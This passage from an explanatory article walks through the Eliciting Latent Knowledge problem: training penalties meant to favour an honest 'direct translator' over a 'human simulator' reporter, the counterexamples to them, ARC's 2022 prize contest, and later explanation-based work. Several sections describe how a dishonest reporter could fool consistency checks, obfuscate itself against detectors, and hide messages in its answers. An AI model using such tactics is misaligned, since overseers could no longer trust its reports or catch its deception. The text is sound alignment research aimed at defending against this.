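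The builder's argument about reusing inference needs level 2, because the translator has to reach the answer with little work beyond the predictor's own. The easy-inference counterexample also needs level 2. Its translator may take 10¹⁰ steps, which is slow compared with the simulator but adds little to the work of a predictor with 10¹³ nodes. Christiano similarly replied to Demski that translation can be arbitrarily complex, but he did not think this was true relative to the predictor, so training both might not be much harder than training the predictor alone.

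Hubinger's objection also works at level 2, as long as nothing limits the translator's length. Level 1 is too weak for any of these rulings. Demski thought it might be enough to rule out deception, since a deceiver has to know that it could have told the truth, but a human simulator can give wrong answers without knowing this.

Demski's provisional formula for level 2 needs care. It counts a fact as known if a program can read it off a record of the predictor's computation, and if the program's length K and running time T satisfy

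K + log T < L

for some chosen limit L. With logarithms to base 2, the left side is Levin's cost, in which running time hardly counts. A translator of 50,000 bits that takes 10¹⁰ steps has a total of about 50,033. Now take a 5,000-bit program that breaks the 128-bit cipher by trying every key. If each trial takes 4,000 steps, the total is only about 5,140. Any limit that admits the translator would therefore also count the encrypted message as known, contrary to the example of the encrypted book. A judge who wants to exclude such cases should limit running time separately.

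### Charging for everything behind an answer

The ordinary speed penalty covers only the reporter's own computation. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing the predictor's computation. The human simulator has to read the forecast footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can read the nodes about the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. The builder can therefore let the reporter choose which results to read and penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them. This resembles attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring the earliest one that works.

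The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, repeat all the predictor's work itself, and incur almost no penalty. The sample code gives the reporter the predictor's inputs and the random numbers used to draw a possible outcome, from which it can recompute any result it needs. Later results take longer to recompute because they require the intermediate ones, so an ordinary penalty on running time covers both what the reporter reads and what it computes.

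Suppose the predictor simulates ten minutes in the vault, and each minute takes a million steps. In minute 3, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. In minute 8, the screen rips. The question is whether the diamond is in the room at the end of minute 3.

The translator can answer "No" after three simulated minutes, which takes 3,010,000 steps, including 10,000 of its own. The simulator must determine whether people will notice the theft, so it needs all ten minutes of footage and then a million steps of human inference, or 11,000,000 steps. Even if human inference took no steps, the translator would be more than three times as fast.

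The advantage depends on when the event happens. For a question about the end of minute 10, the translator needs the whole simulation too, and the totals are 10,010,000 and 11,000,000. The totals differ only because of the reporters' own work, and the easy-inference counterexample can reverse that difference. A builder who relies on the downstream penalty should therefore train on questions about events well before the end of the footage.

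### The robber who tampers first

The new penalty favors a reporter that reads results gradually and answers as soon as more computation would add more penalty than benefit. The reporter may use a faster, less accurate model to look for an argument that settles the answer early. An honest reporter would stop when it finds a good argument that the diamond is in the room, but a bad reporter can also stop early, when it finds a good argument that people will believe the diamond is there.

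Christiano and colleagues showed how this goes wrong with a very competent robber. The robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, people will believe the diamond is in place whether or not the robber later steals it. The early-stopping reporter answers "Yes", and the robber may then take the diamond.

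Here a reporter can tell what people will believe from the tampering alone, whereas the earlier argument assumed that it needs the complete footage. The SmartVault might tamper with the camera in this way itself, since its search favours plans that the reporter describes as safe.

The shortcut must help during training to be selected, but it can do so even when nobody steals the diamond. Suppose that in one training episode out of 200, the camera jams in minute 2 and shows an ordinary picture of the diamond from then on. There is no theft, so "Yes" is the correct label for the question about minute 10. An honest reporter simulates all ten minutes. The early-stopping reporter answers this episode's question after simulating only two, but it spends 80,000 steps in every episode looking for reasons to stop. Suppose the reporters' own work is otherwise equal and can be left out.

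The early stopper saves eight simulated minutes in one episode out of 200, which is 0.04 minutes per episode on average:

| | One minute takes 10⁶ steps | One minute takes 10⁹ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| Average saving from stopping early | 40,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Cost of looking for a reason to stop | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Early-stopping reporter | 10,040,000 | 9,960,080,000 |

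With the smaller predictor, the search takes more time than it saves, so the honest reporter is faster. With the larger one, the bad reporter is faster, even if the camera jams in only one episode out of 50,000. Removing some of the episodes with a jammed camera from the training set may therefore help very little.

The early stopper can save even more time with a looser rule, answering "Yes" as soon as people seem very unlikely to become very confident that the diamond is gone. If training penalises only answers that people confidently reject, this is often safe long before anyone's final belief is clear.

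A builder might try to remove the reward for stopping early. For a question about minute T, the penalty could count at least T minutes of simulation, even if the reporter stops sooner. The early stopper would then be penalized for ten minutes of simulation as well as its search. But the ordinary human simulator would be penalized for the same ten minutes on a question about the end of the footage, and with a large predictor its own inference may take less computation than translation, so the builder would again need hard questions.

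Another objection is that the predictor may not track the theft. Once the camera can show only a diamond, the rest of the footage may not depend on what the robber does, so an efficient predictor doesn't need to compute it. The reporter's wrong answer then isn't clearly a failure to report information the predictor has. The breaker can repair the test case by letting the theft affect the footage in a way that means nothing to people, such as a faint pattern of noise when the vault door opens. The predictor then needs to track the theft while people still see nothing suspicious, which is enough for a failure at Demski's level 2.

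Unlike the plain human simulator, the early-stopping reporter may translate the predictor's results to find the answer in episodes where people's beliefs don't become predictable early. This could help the builder, because honest translation would then be one of the reporter's parts. Christiano and colleagues would be happy with a penalty that achieved this much, even if honesty were not the best policy overall. They thought the hardest part of the problem might be finding any task for which the best reporter has to know how to translate.

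If the builder knew which shortcuts the reporter would use, training could search for a translator that scores well in combination with them, and the builder could then keep only the translator. In general nobody knows the shortcuts, because they depend on the predictor, the human's model and the training questions. Christiano and colleagues suggested finding them with imitative generalisation. People with AI assistance would try to score as well as possible under the penalty, while training searched for the information that helped them most, including the translator. These people could later use that information to answer honestly. The method requires a penalty strong enough to make translation useful, and Christiano and colleagues thought they had a less than 50 per cent chance of improving their penalties that far.

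## Adding consistency checks across many inputs

A speed penalty fails when the human simulator's work is easy, so the builder can try to give the simulator more work. Christiano and colleagues suggested comparing a reporter's answers across many situations, because answers that each look reasonable may contradict one another. A simulator would then have to keep a false account consistent across them all, and might lose its speed advantage.

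Suppose a thief props a photograph in front of the vault's camera in two episodes with almost the same actions and footage. The photograph slips in the first episode and stays up in the second. If the reporter describes tampering only in the first, a person comparing the two may suspect that the reporter mentions tampering only when people can see it. The person doesn't need to know what happened in the second episode, so the comparison can use situations that nobody can label.

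### Two provers in separate rooms

The plain human simulator processes each input separately and gives the answer that would convince a person about that input. If training compares answers across a random set of inputs, the simulator has no information about which other inputs its answer must be consistent with. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten inputs from 1,000.

Christiano and colleagues compared this to a result about interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a far more powerful prover who wants the verifier to accept some claim. A single prover hears every question and can work out the most convincing reply each time. If there are two provers who can't communicate, neither knows what the other was asked, so they need a story that stays consistent whatever questions each of them gets. Finding a false story that does this is generally impossible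 even in exponential time, while honest provers can describe the facts. The verifier can therefore check many more kinds of claim with two provers than with one.

A reporter answering questions about two inputs resembles the two provers, and its fixed weights are like a strategy they agreed on beforehand. But in the mathematical result, the verifier's questions are designed so that a false story is likely to fail. Nobody has shown that this is true of the checks people can apply to a reporter.

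### The correlation that gives the simulator away

In Christiano and colleagues' worked example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Some action sequences have an innocent-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor models how this can corrupt nearby memory and help disable the camera. People can notice X but don't know that it matters.

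| Probability given X | Predictor | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The vault tampers with the camera | 49% | 1% |
| The vault stops the robber | 1% | 1% |
| The diamond looks safe | about 50% | about 2% |

The diamond looks safe if either of the first two events happens. If they are independent, the exact figures in the last row are 49.51% and 1.99%.

We can run the predictor on many action sequences with property X. For each sequence, the reporter outputs whether there was tampering and whether the vault stopped the robber. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of sequences, a stopped robber in 1%, and both in about 0.5% (0.49 × 0.01).

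The footage comes from the predictor, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the episodes. For each of those, the human simulator works out what a person would conclude. To a person, tampering and a stopped robber are equally good explanations, so each has a probability of 1/1.99, or about 50%. The probability of both is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.5%. In the other half of the episodes, the footage shows a theft and the simulator reports neither event, so the overall probabilities are about 25% for tampering, 25% for a stopped robber and 0.25% for both.

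Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the simulator's "both". That figure is correct for episodes in which the diamond looks safe, but the share of all episodes with X is half that, or 0.25%. The argument still holds, because two independent events with a probability of 25% each would coincide in about 6% of episodes.

| In 1,000 episodes with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
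| Reports tampering | 490 | 249 |
| Reports a stopped robber | 10 | 249 |
| Reports both | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Would report both if the answers were independent | 5 | 62 |

The simulator's two answers are negatively correlated, which distinguishes it from the translator. The simulator reports tampering 1% of the time when it reports a stopped robber and 33% of the time when it doesn't. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time in both cases. The simulator's answers are correlated because a person who has one explanation for the safe-looking footage doesn't need the other.

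This happens only because the diamond looks safe more often than people expect. Let a be the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe given X, and let h be the human's. The simulator multiplies each of the human's probabilities by a/h, including the probability of both events. Independence would require multiplying the probability of both by (a/h)², so the simulator reports "both" h/a times as often as independence would imply. Here h/a is about 0.04. If the diamond looked safe in 1% of episodes, h/a would be about 2, and the correlation would be positive.

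The builder therefore has to find out whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe, and penalise the matching correlation. Running the reporter on random inputs is enough to show which, but if only one action sequence in 10,000 has property X, collecting 1,000 examples takes ten million runs. To find examples more efficiently, Christiano and colleagues suggested searching for tests that the reporter is likely to fail.

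### When honest answers are correlated too

The two events may not be independent. For example, the vault might have the resources to tamper with the camera or stop the robber, but not both. The translator's answers in the example would then have a correlation of about −0.1, and the simulator's about −0.3. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the simulator's correlation will always be more negative than the translator's if the diamond looks safe more often than people expect.

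That is true in this example but not in general. Suppose that, given some other property, the vault tampers in half of the episodes and stops the robber in the other half, so the diamond always looks safe. People also give each event a probability of one half, but they think the two are independent, so they expect the diamond to look safe only 75% of the time. The translator's answers have a correlation of −1. The simulator reports tampering alone, a stopped robber alone, and both, each a third of the time, which gives a correlation of −0.5. A penalty on negative correlations would therefore be higher for the honest translator than for the simulator. The builder has to allow for people's mistaken beliefs about how the two events are related, as well as about how often the diamond looks safe.

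### Reversing the correlation

The breaker can win only if some false story passes the checks and the bad reporter can find it with little computation.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that such a story always exists. Otherwise, consistency alone would determine the truth, whereas people normally also rely on other assumptions, such as expecting simple models that have worked before to keep working. In the example, swapping the translator's figures easily produces a false story. A reporter could report tampering in 1% of episodes with X, a stopped robber in 49%, and both in 0.49%. This fits the footage exactly as well as the truth and shows no correlation between tampering and stopped robbers. It implies that X helps the vault stop robbers, and people who don't understand X can't tell that this is wrong.

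Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't settle whether every check has such a loophole, because it covers only training strategies that are indifferent between agents that all perform optimally in training. A consistency check removes that indifference if it gives the honest reporter a better score, but not if a dishonest reporter passes equally well. The theorem also assumes that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't address the problem of translation.

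For the correlation checks, Christiano and colleagues sketched how a bad reporter could find a false story:

1. Run the human simulator on the current input to get an initial set of probabilities.
2. Look for a property of the input that would make two of the simulator's answers suspiciously correlated. In the example, the property is X and the answers are about tampering and a stopped robber.
3. Work out whether the correlation will be positive or negative, which depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe.
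4. Change the probabilities to push the correlation the other way, without changing what they imply about the footage. The plain simulator reports both events in 0.5% of the episodes in which the diamond looks safe. Raising this to 17% removes the correlation. The reporter then reports tampering in 29% of all episodes with X, a stopped robber in 29%, and both in 8.4%.
5. Repeat this for enough properties to bring the penalty down.

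Most of this work depends only on the human's model, so it takes the same amount of computation however large the predictor is. The exception is the third step, finding out how people's expectations are wrong. The obvious way to do this is to run the predictor on several inputs with property X, which could take far longer than translating if the predictor is huge.

The breaker responds by giving the bad reporter a model of intermediate size. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the human's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N, and the predictor 10¹² × N. When the intermediate model disagrees with the human's, the human is probably wrong, so the reporter can find many human errors without running the predictor.

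To compare the computation required, suppose that running a model takes one step per unit of size and that the translator reads a thousandth of the predictor. The numbers of runs are also invented. The table leaves out the human inference, which the breaker again has to assume is easy.

| Reporter | Steps per answer |
|---|---|
| Bad reporter that runs the predictor 100 times | 10¹⁴ × N |
| Direct translator | 10⁹ × N |
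| Bad reporter that runs the intermediate model 10,000 times | 2 × 10⁴ × N |

The translator is 100,000 times faster than the bad reporter if the bad reporter doesn't use the intermediate model, and 50,000 times slower if it does. If the builder also penalises description length, the judge should count the bits needed to specify the intermediate model, or to locate it if it already exists inside the predictor.

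### What the intermediate model misses

A model of size 2N can't contain all the knowledge in a model 10¹² times the size of the human's, so the builder can look for properties like X that help with tampering in ways the intermediate model doesn't represent. On inputs involving these properties, the bad reporter won't identify which correlation to reverse, so it will fail the check while the translator passes.

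Whether this is enough depends on how heavily the builder weights consistency. Suppose failing every check would add w to a reporter's penalty. If the bad reporter fails 10% of the checks and the translator fails none, inconsistency adds 0.1w to the bad reporter's penalty. The translator's running time adds 1 to its own penalty, while the bad reporter's running time adds almost nothing, so the translator wins when w is above 10. The breaker can then make the predictor ten times as large, which raises the required weight to 100. As with the exchange rate between bits and steps, the builder has to choose w before seeing the test case.

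The breaker may instead be able to show that the gap is small. The largest differences between the predictor and the human produce the most suspicious correlations, and an intermediate model may find most of those. If it misses only 1% of them, w has to be above 100 even for the original predictor.

Raising the weight also stops working if the translator itself fails some checks. People are systematically wrong about some things, so some true answers will look inconsistent to them. If the translator fails 12% of the checks and the bad reporter fails 10%, the bad reporter has the lower penalty whatever the weight. Christiano and colleagues noticed that their bad reporter could look more consistent than an honest one, because it can add whatever correlations the check rewards. They had "very little idea" whether this would rule out the approach.

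A builder can partly prevent this by giving no extra credit once a suspicious correlation has disappeared. In the example with X, the translator's answers are uncorrelated, so it would have the lowest possible penalty. But in the case where the vault never does both, honest answers are negatively correlated, and a reporter could still lower its penalty by hiding that correlation.

### How firmly to rule for the breaker

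Christiano and colleagues called their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". They thought it quite possible that some check gives direct translation a large speed advantage. Their procedure for the bad reporter was a rough sketch. Before rejecting a particular method, they said, they would want to write out the checks and the cheating procedure precisely and verify that the cheat gets a low loss.

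The builder's side is equally unfinished. Checks could take many forms. For example, a person might know that an object is likely to be in the same place a moment later, or that one event makes another more likely, without knowing by how much. A general method has to tolerate people's mistakes without letting every reporter pass, and it has to specify the situations over which it compares answers. Christiano and colleagues did not pursue these questions because they didn't know how to build a working algorithm even from a simple check that the honest reporter passes perfectly.

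A judge can reasonably admit the intermediate-model reporter as a counterexample to the correlation checks, since nobody has shown that it is implausible. That ruling shouldn't extend to a different, more specific check. If a builder proposes one, the breaker should have to show how a bad reporter could pass it and how much complexity or computation this requires. In the prize contest that followed, the Alignment Research Center again treated consistency checks as a way to make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed, and looked for facts that the checks don't constrain.

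### A translator inside a dishonest reporter

As with the early-stopping reporter, the builder can settle for a cheapest reporter that is dishonest overall but contains a direct translator. Suppose that three reporters answer the training questions equally well and have these penalties:

| What the reporter uses | Penalty in case A | Penalty in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator only | 100 | 100 |
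| Shortcuts only | 90 | 50 |
| Direct translator and shortcuts | 60 | 60 |

Training selects a dishonest reporter in both cases, but the builder has something to extract only in case A. The reporter that stops early when the robber tampers with the camera belongs in case A if it translates whenever its shortcuts don't apply. The reporter with the intermediate model belongs in case B because it never translates the predictor's knowledge. If the builder can make this reporter fail often enough on inputs where the intermediate model misses something, the best reporter may be a mixture that translates on those inputs, which would turn case B into case A.

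Christiano and colleagues planned to extract the translator with imitative generalisation, which searches for information that helps people score well. People would use this information to answer the reporter's training questions as well as to forecast footage, so it has to help with questions about diamonds. A model would learn to imitate these people so that they don't have to be asked about every candidate. After training, the people would stop using the shortcuts and answer with the translator.

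The plan still lacks a penalty that reliably produces case A. Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about combining consistency checks with penalties on running time and on reading results that the predictor computes late.

Imitative generalisation also has to find good strategies at least as well as ordinary gradient descent does. People's background knowledge might make the search easier, but the search has to produce information that people can use, which may take much more computation than building the same knowledge directly into a network. A method that needs far more computation than ordinary training would fail the builder's own requirements even if it found the translator.

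People must also be able to tell which parts of the information are the translator and which are shortcuts. A program labelled "finds the diamond" might really compute whether people will believe the diamond is there, and it would give the same answers as a program that does find the diamond on every question people can check. Christiano and colleagues hoped that people's sense of what is plausible would help the search. They also hoped that examining why a reporter is consistent might expose a human simulator. Until one of these approaches works, a builder who extracts a supposed translator still has to show that it isn't a human simulator.

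## Rulings after the report: the prize contest, circuit size and later work

None of the penalties from 2021 reliably selected the direct translator, so in January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered the public prizes for training strategies. Entrants acted as builders, and ARC's researchers acted as breakers and judges. Many of the researchers' rulings depended on whether the bad reporter would be simpler and faster than the translator.

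### What earned a prize

A strategy earned a prize of at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample that the organisers had already described, so that a breaker would need to specify something new about the test case to defeat it. The strategy could still win if a breaker was able to do this. The organisers offered up to $50,000 for an idea they had not considered, if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. If they posted a counterexample during the contest, later submissions had to handle it too.

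The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the top amount offered. Most submissions explored approaches the organisers had already considered. The organisers acknowledged that they made many fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. They also warned that not winning a prize was little indication of a proposal's value.

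### What makes a test case hard

The organisers published a list of features that a breaker could use. A new strategy had to work in a world with all of them, or come with an argument that some were impossible or incompatible. The table pairs each feature with a strategy it defeats.

| Feature of the test case | Strategy it works against |
|---|---|
| The predictor's concepts differ so much from people's that the translator may need a very long description. | Penalising description length |
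| The human's model is simpler than the predictor's, by any margin. | Penalising description length |
| The predictor can be any size, and each human concept depends on a constant fraction of it. | Penalising running time |
| People can't think of questions that force the human simulator into hard inference. | Penalising running time on harder questions |
| A reporter can sometimes predict what people will believe before it knows the truth. | Penalising the use of results that the predictor computes late |
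| The large predictor has a description shorter than the human's model. | Penalising reporters that fit many predictors |
| Some plans for tampering don't look suspicious to people. | Having people inspect the plans |
| After the tampering, it may be that no further action reveals it. | Checking afterwards |
| Undetectable tampering has nothing recognisable in common with detectable tampering. | Generalising from tampering that people caught |

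The human's model can be simpler than the predictor's, even though the predictor has the shorter description, if "simpler" means having fewer nodes and arrows. A huge predictor may have a short description because it follows a few short laws.

A builder who proposed a penalty was supposed to have at least one concrete case with all nine features and check that the penalty favoured the translator there. The organisers also gave the breaker a general tactic of supposing that the model chooses whatever output minimises the builder's loss. The builder then had to explain why training would disfavour such a model, or why their strategy would work anyway.

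### Small changes to the human simulator

Some proposals rewarded a property that the translator has and the plain human simulator lacks. The breaker's usual reply was to change the simulator until it had the property too. If human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation, a slightly altered simulator is still simpler and faster. Writing S for the simulator's cost, T for the translator's and d for the cost of the change, the altered simulator wins whenever

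d < T − S

When two episodes have the same footage but only one involves a theft, only the translator gives different answers for the two. One group of proposals relied on this difference, which a builder could use by rewarding answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The breaker's reporter works out which possible worlds a person would consider consistent with the footage, picks one using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers now vary with the predictor's state but reveal nothing about the diamond. With the invented figures from earlier sections, the simulator takes 20,000 bits and the translator takes 50,000. If the instructions for picking a world take 500 bits, the altered simulator takes 20,500, so a simplicity prior still favours it by a wide margin. The organisers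 regarded this gap as part of their existing list, so the best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

Another group tried to detect the human simulator by looking for the model of a person inside it. A builder could train a second network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity and penalise the reporter if the second network succeeds. Alternatively, the builder could measure how small a change would turn the reporter into a good predictor of people.

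The breaker responds with an obfuscated human simulator, which gives the same answers through computations made deliberately hard to read or reuse. Cryptographers widely consider a very strong form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, to be plausible. It would make the reporter useless for almost anything except running it as it is. The organisers thought that simpler scrambling would defeat each of the specific proposals. If unscrambling the reporter is harder than learning to predict people from scratch, reading it does not help the second network.

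Two attempts to repair the penalty on reporters that fit many predictors also penalised any reporter that was easy to adapt to do so. The same reply defeated both. An obfuscated simulator that checks its predictor is hard to adapt, and the breaker can assume that it is still simpler than the translator.

How much extra length and running time this argument can tolerate depends on what they grow with. Suppose obfuscation makes the simulator 1,000 times as long and 1,000 times as slow, so that it takes 20 million bits and a billion steps. A translator that takes 50,000 bits and 10,000 steps is then shorter and faster. But the list allows the breaker to pick a world in which translation takes 50 million bits and ten billion steps, and there the obfuscated simulator is shorter and faster. Under the worst-case standard, a fixed addition to the simulator's length and running time, or a fixed multiple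 of them, is therefore never enough for the builder.

The altered simulator has more trouble staying faster than the translator if its extra computation grows with the size of the predictor. If it had to read every node of a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, it would be slower than a translator that reads one node in a thousand, and a bigger predictor would widen the gap. But the builder can't just reward sensitivity to every node, because the translator would fail that test too. The builder needs a requirement that the translator can meet with little extra computation, but that takes the simulator more and more computation as translation gets harder.

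### When the breaker needs a new assumption

A proposal won a prize if the breaker could defeat it only by assuming something substantially worse about the world. Proposals that make the reporter useful to another AI system illustrate how the organisers applied this test. In the most common version, a second model tries to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and the reporter earns a reward when its answers help. Random answers are of little use to a second model with limited computing power, so the randomising reporter no longer does well.

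The reporter can hide messages in its answers. If it can phrase "The diamond is on the pedestal" in eight ways, its choice of phrasing can carry three bits, while an honest yes or no carries at most one. It can also make up answers to questions whose answers people can't check. Suppose there are 20 such questions, and the honest answer to each is "No" 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Honest answers then carry about 9.4 bits in total, but made-up answers can carry 20. The organisers thought channels like these are essentially always available, so they gave only an honorable mention to a proposal that such channels defeated.

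Stronger proposals removed the choice of phrasing and required the answers to be consistent with one another. The reporter then has to hide its message in its choice of which complete, believable world to describe. This may take too much computation, but the breaker can assume that some facts are easy to vary without affecting anything else, such as the organisers' example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A builder can exclude questions that have nothing to do with the vault, but the footage also leaves open whether someone tampered with the camera. Assuming that a reporter can encode messages in such facts with little computation is a substantive addition to the list, so these proposals won prizes.

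Another prize-winning idea was to compress the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. The compressed version should contain enough information to answer many questions but too little to reconstruct the footage. Without the ability to reconstruct the footage, it should be hard for the reporter to predict what people will believe.

In the counterexample, the compressor simulates the human itself. It computes the probability a person would assign to each possible set of answers, then records the answers in the shortest code for that distribution. This code is shorter than any that would help a translator, because it leaves out every detail that means nothing to people. The reporter decodes it and repeats the person's mistakes.

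The organisers were not sure that anyone could compute this. The simplest method lists every possible world. With 40 yes-or-no questions there are about 10¹² sets of answers, so even one step per set would take longer than a translation of 10¹⁰ steps. With 100 questions there are about 10³⁰ sets. The breaker therefore needs a shortcut. For example, if the 100 questions fall into ten unrelated groups of ten, the compressor can handle each group separately and consider only 10,240 sets of answers. The organisers accepted that such shortcuts exist in some settings, but counted this as a further pessimistic assumption. In practice they expected the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

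One proposal was meant to avoid comparing total lengths by training a series of reporters for gradually larger predictors. The builder penalises the change from one reporter to the next instead of each reporter's length. With a small predictor, the translator takes 5,000 bits and the simulator takes 20,000, so training favours the translator. If the translator needs only a 500-bit update for each later predictor, training should keep updating it, even after its total length passes 20,000 bits.

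The breaker then lets the predictor add a new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor that tracks moving objects might also begin to simulate individual cells and average the two forecasts. Translating the new method may take 50,000 bits all at once, even if the method has little weight at first, while a human simulator for that part takes 20,000. Training adds the simulator, leaving the reporter honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

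It was sometimes unclear whether a counterexample was new. Several proposals penalised the reporter for reading too many of the predictor's internal values. A reporter that can choose which values to read may need fewer of them to predict what people will believe than to determine what is true. The counterexample with the robber who tampers first has the same structure but concerns time instead of the number of values. The organisers found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such a proposal deserved a prize. They rarely had to decide, because most of these proposals had other components that required a more complex counterexample.

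### A repair based on circuit size

Evan Hubinger and Kate Woolverton did not find any of the contest's approaches much more compelling than a prior based on circuit size, measured in logic gates. They proposed a stronger version that requires the reporter to answer every training question correctly and pass a consistency check. It penalizes the reporter for its own gates, and adds a further penalty if the reporter would work with predictors much simpler than the real one.

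They were not very optimistic about the consistency check, because a bad reporter can imitate people where people know the answer and use any consistent story for the rest. But making up that story takes extra gates that the translator doesn't need.

The last part repairs the 2021 penalty on reporters that fit many predictors. A reporter can cheat that penalty by storing a description of the predictor, but Hubinger and Woolverton had found a way that takes less information. A human simulator can store the real predictor's norm, a single number, and give nonsensical answers for any predictor with a smaller norm. The search in the sample code then finds no simpler alternative, and the simulator avoids nearly all of the penalty.

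Let M be the real predictor, f the reporter, and c the number of gates in a circuit. Among reporters that meet the other conditions, Hubinger and Woolverton's prior is

p\*(f) = p(f) × p(M′ = M | f works with M′)

The second factor is the chance of getting the real predictor by drawing at random from all those that f works with, where smaller circuits are likelier. Storing only the predictor's size barely raises this chance, since an enormous number of circuits have the same size. In gates, the total cost is roughly

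c\*(f) ≈ c(f) + c(M) − c(smallest M′ that f works with)

The same cheat works against this approximation unless the builder pads smaller predictors with random gates so that a reporter can't recognise them by their size.

Suppose the predictor has a million gates, and 100,000 of them model people. The simulator has 200,000 gates and reuses that model of people, so the smallest predictor it works with has 100,000 gates, while the translator needs the whole predictor.

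| Reporter | Own gates | Smallest predictor it works with | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,050,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Human simulator | 200,000 | 100,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Simulator that checks every other gate | at least 1,100,000 | 1,000,000 | at least 1,100,000 |
| Simulator with a 50,000-gate check | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

The translator is more than five times the simulator's size but still has the lower penalty. In general, it beats the plain simulator if it has fewer gates than the combined total for the simulator and the part of the predictor that doesn't model people.

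The bad reporter no longer gains by checking the predictor gate by gate, because each gate it checks adds one gate to the smallest compatible predictor but at least one to the reporter. A similar cheat worked against description length, but short laws don't help against circuit size, because a predictor that applies them to a trillion atoms needs separate gates for each atom.

The proposal could still fail in the case shown in the last row of the table, where a small circuit can recognise the real predictor without looking at most of its gates. The simulator then wins by a wide margin. Hubinger and Woolverton could not rule out such a circuit but thought it unlikely, because it would have to be smaller than the predictor without having a shorter description. If its description were shorter, "the smallest thing that passes this check" would be a shorter description of the predictor than the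 shortest one, which is impossible. A translator much larger than the predictor, such as one with five million gates in the case above, also loses to the plain simulator.

A translator smaller than the predictor causes a different problem, because it may work with a small substitute predictor that runs the human's inference and converts the conclusions back into the real predictor's format. If this substitute has far fewer gates than the real predictor, the translator loses most of its advantage. Hubinger and Woolverton replied that the translator would still win, because it reuses the predictor's inference while the simulator needs about as many gates as the predictor to do equally well. But in the easy-inference counterexample, the simulator doesn't need that many gates. A breaker could combine a large predictor, easy questions and a conversion that needs few gates, and the builder would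 again have to find harder questions.

Hubinger and Woolverton claimed only that their prior strictly improves on the plain circuit prior. They also expected it to lead to fewer lookup tables, since a reporter that stores facts it could read from the predictor depends less on the predictor, which the prior penalizes. They left open how to implement the prior, but suggested starting from distillation, in which one network learns to copy another.

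### From penalties to explanations

Christiano and colleagues had already mentioned an approach that doesn't depend on which reporter is shorter or faster. Both reporters may give consistent answers, but the translator's agree because they describe one real situation, while the simulator's agree because it predicts what would satisfy a person. If an algorithm could tell these reasons apart, a builder could reject the simulator even if it were shorter and faster.

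This became the main programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three tasks: define what counts as an explanation, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular instance happens because of a particular explanation. In the vault, forecasts usually show a diamond because there is one in front of a working camera. An algorithm with that explanation could raise an alarm if it found that a new forecast showed a diamond for some other reason. The explanations are heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate without a proof, as when someone multiplies the probabilities of two events after finding no reason to think they are related.

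*Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more concrete goal that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) later adopted. ARC aims to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computation. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three independent events happen, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Someone who knows the events are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

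ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of the network's own size, that lets a "mechanistic" algorithm match sampling. ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the algorithm may not extrapolate from the inputs it has examined to those it hasn't. Suppose a network with 100-bit inputs outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs. Sampling then gives an estimated average output of 1. A mechanistic algorithm takes the remaining outputs to average zero by default, so it estimates 100/2¹⁰⁰ unless something in the network's structure justifies a higher estimate.

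Length and running time are used here to limit the explanation instead of to choose between two reporters. In the version meant for practical use, finding the explanation must not take much more computation than training the network. People don't have to understand the explanation, which may be as large and unreadable as the network.

By 2026 there were results for simple cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for a basic type of network with random weights. The method has good guarantees only before training, and according to the paper, it would probably not work well throughout training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC reported experiments on trained language models with one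 to four layers.

The obfuscated reporter also reappeared as a problem for this programme. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) grants that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to watch the training and record each structure as it forms. In the 2022 contest, a judge could assume that the breaker's simulator was already scrambled. Under the new plan, the breaker would also have to explain how training could produce it without leaving usable evidence.

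Winer is much less positive about checking whether a model does well for the right reasons, which is the part closest to the original problem. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on explaining why models perform well at all.

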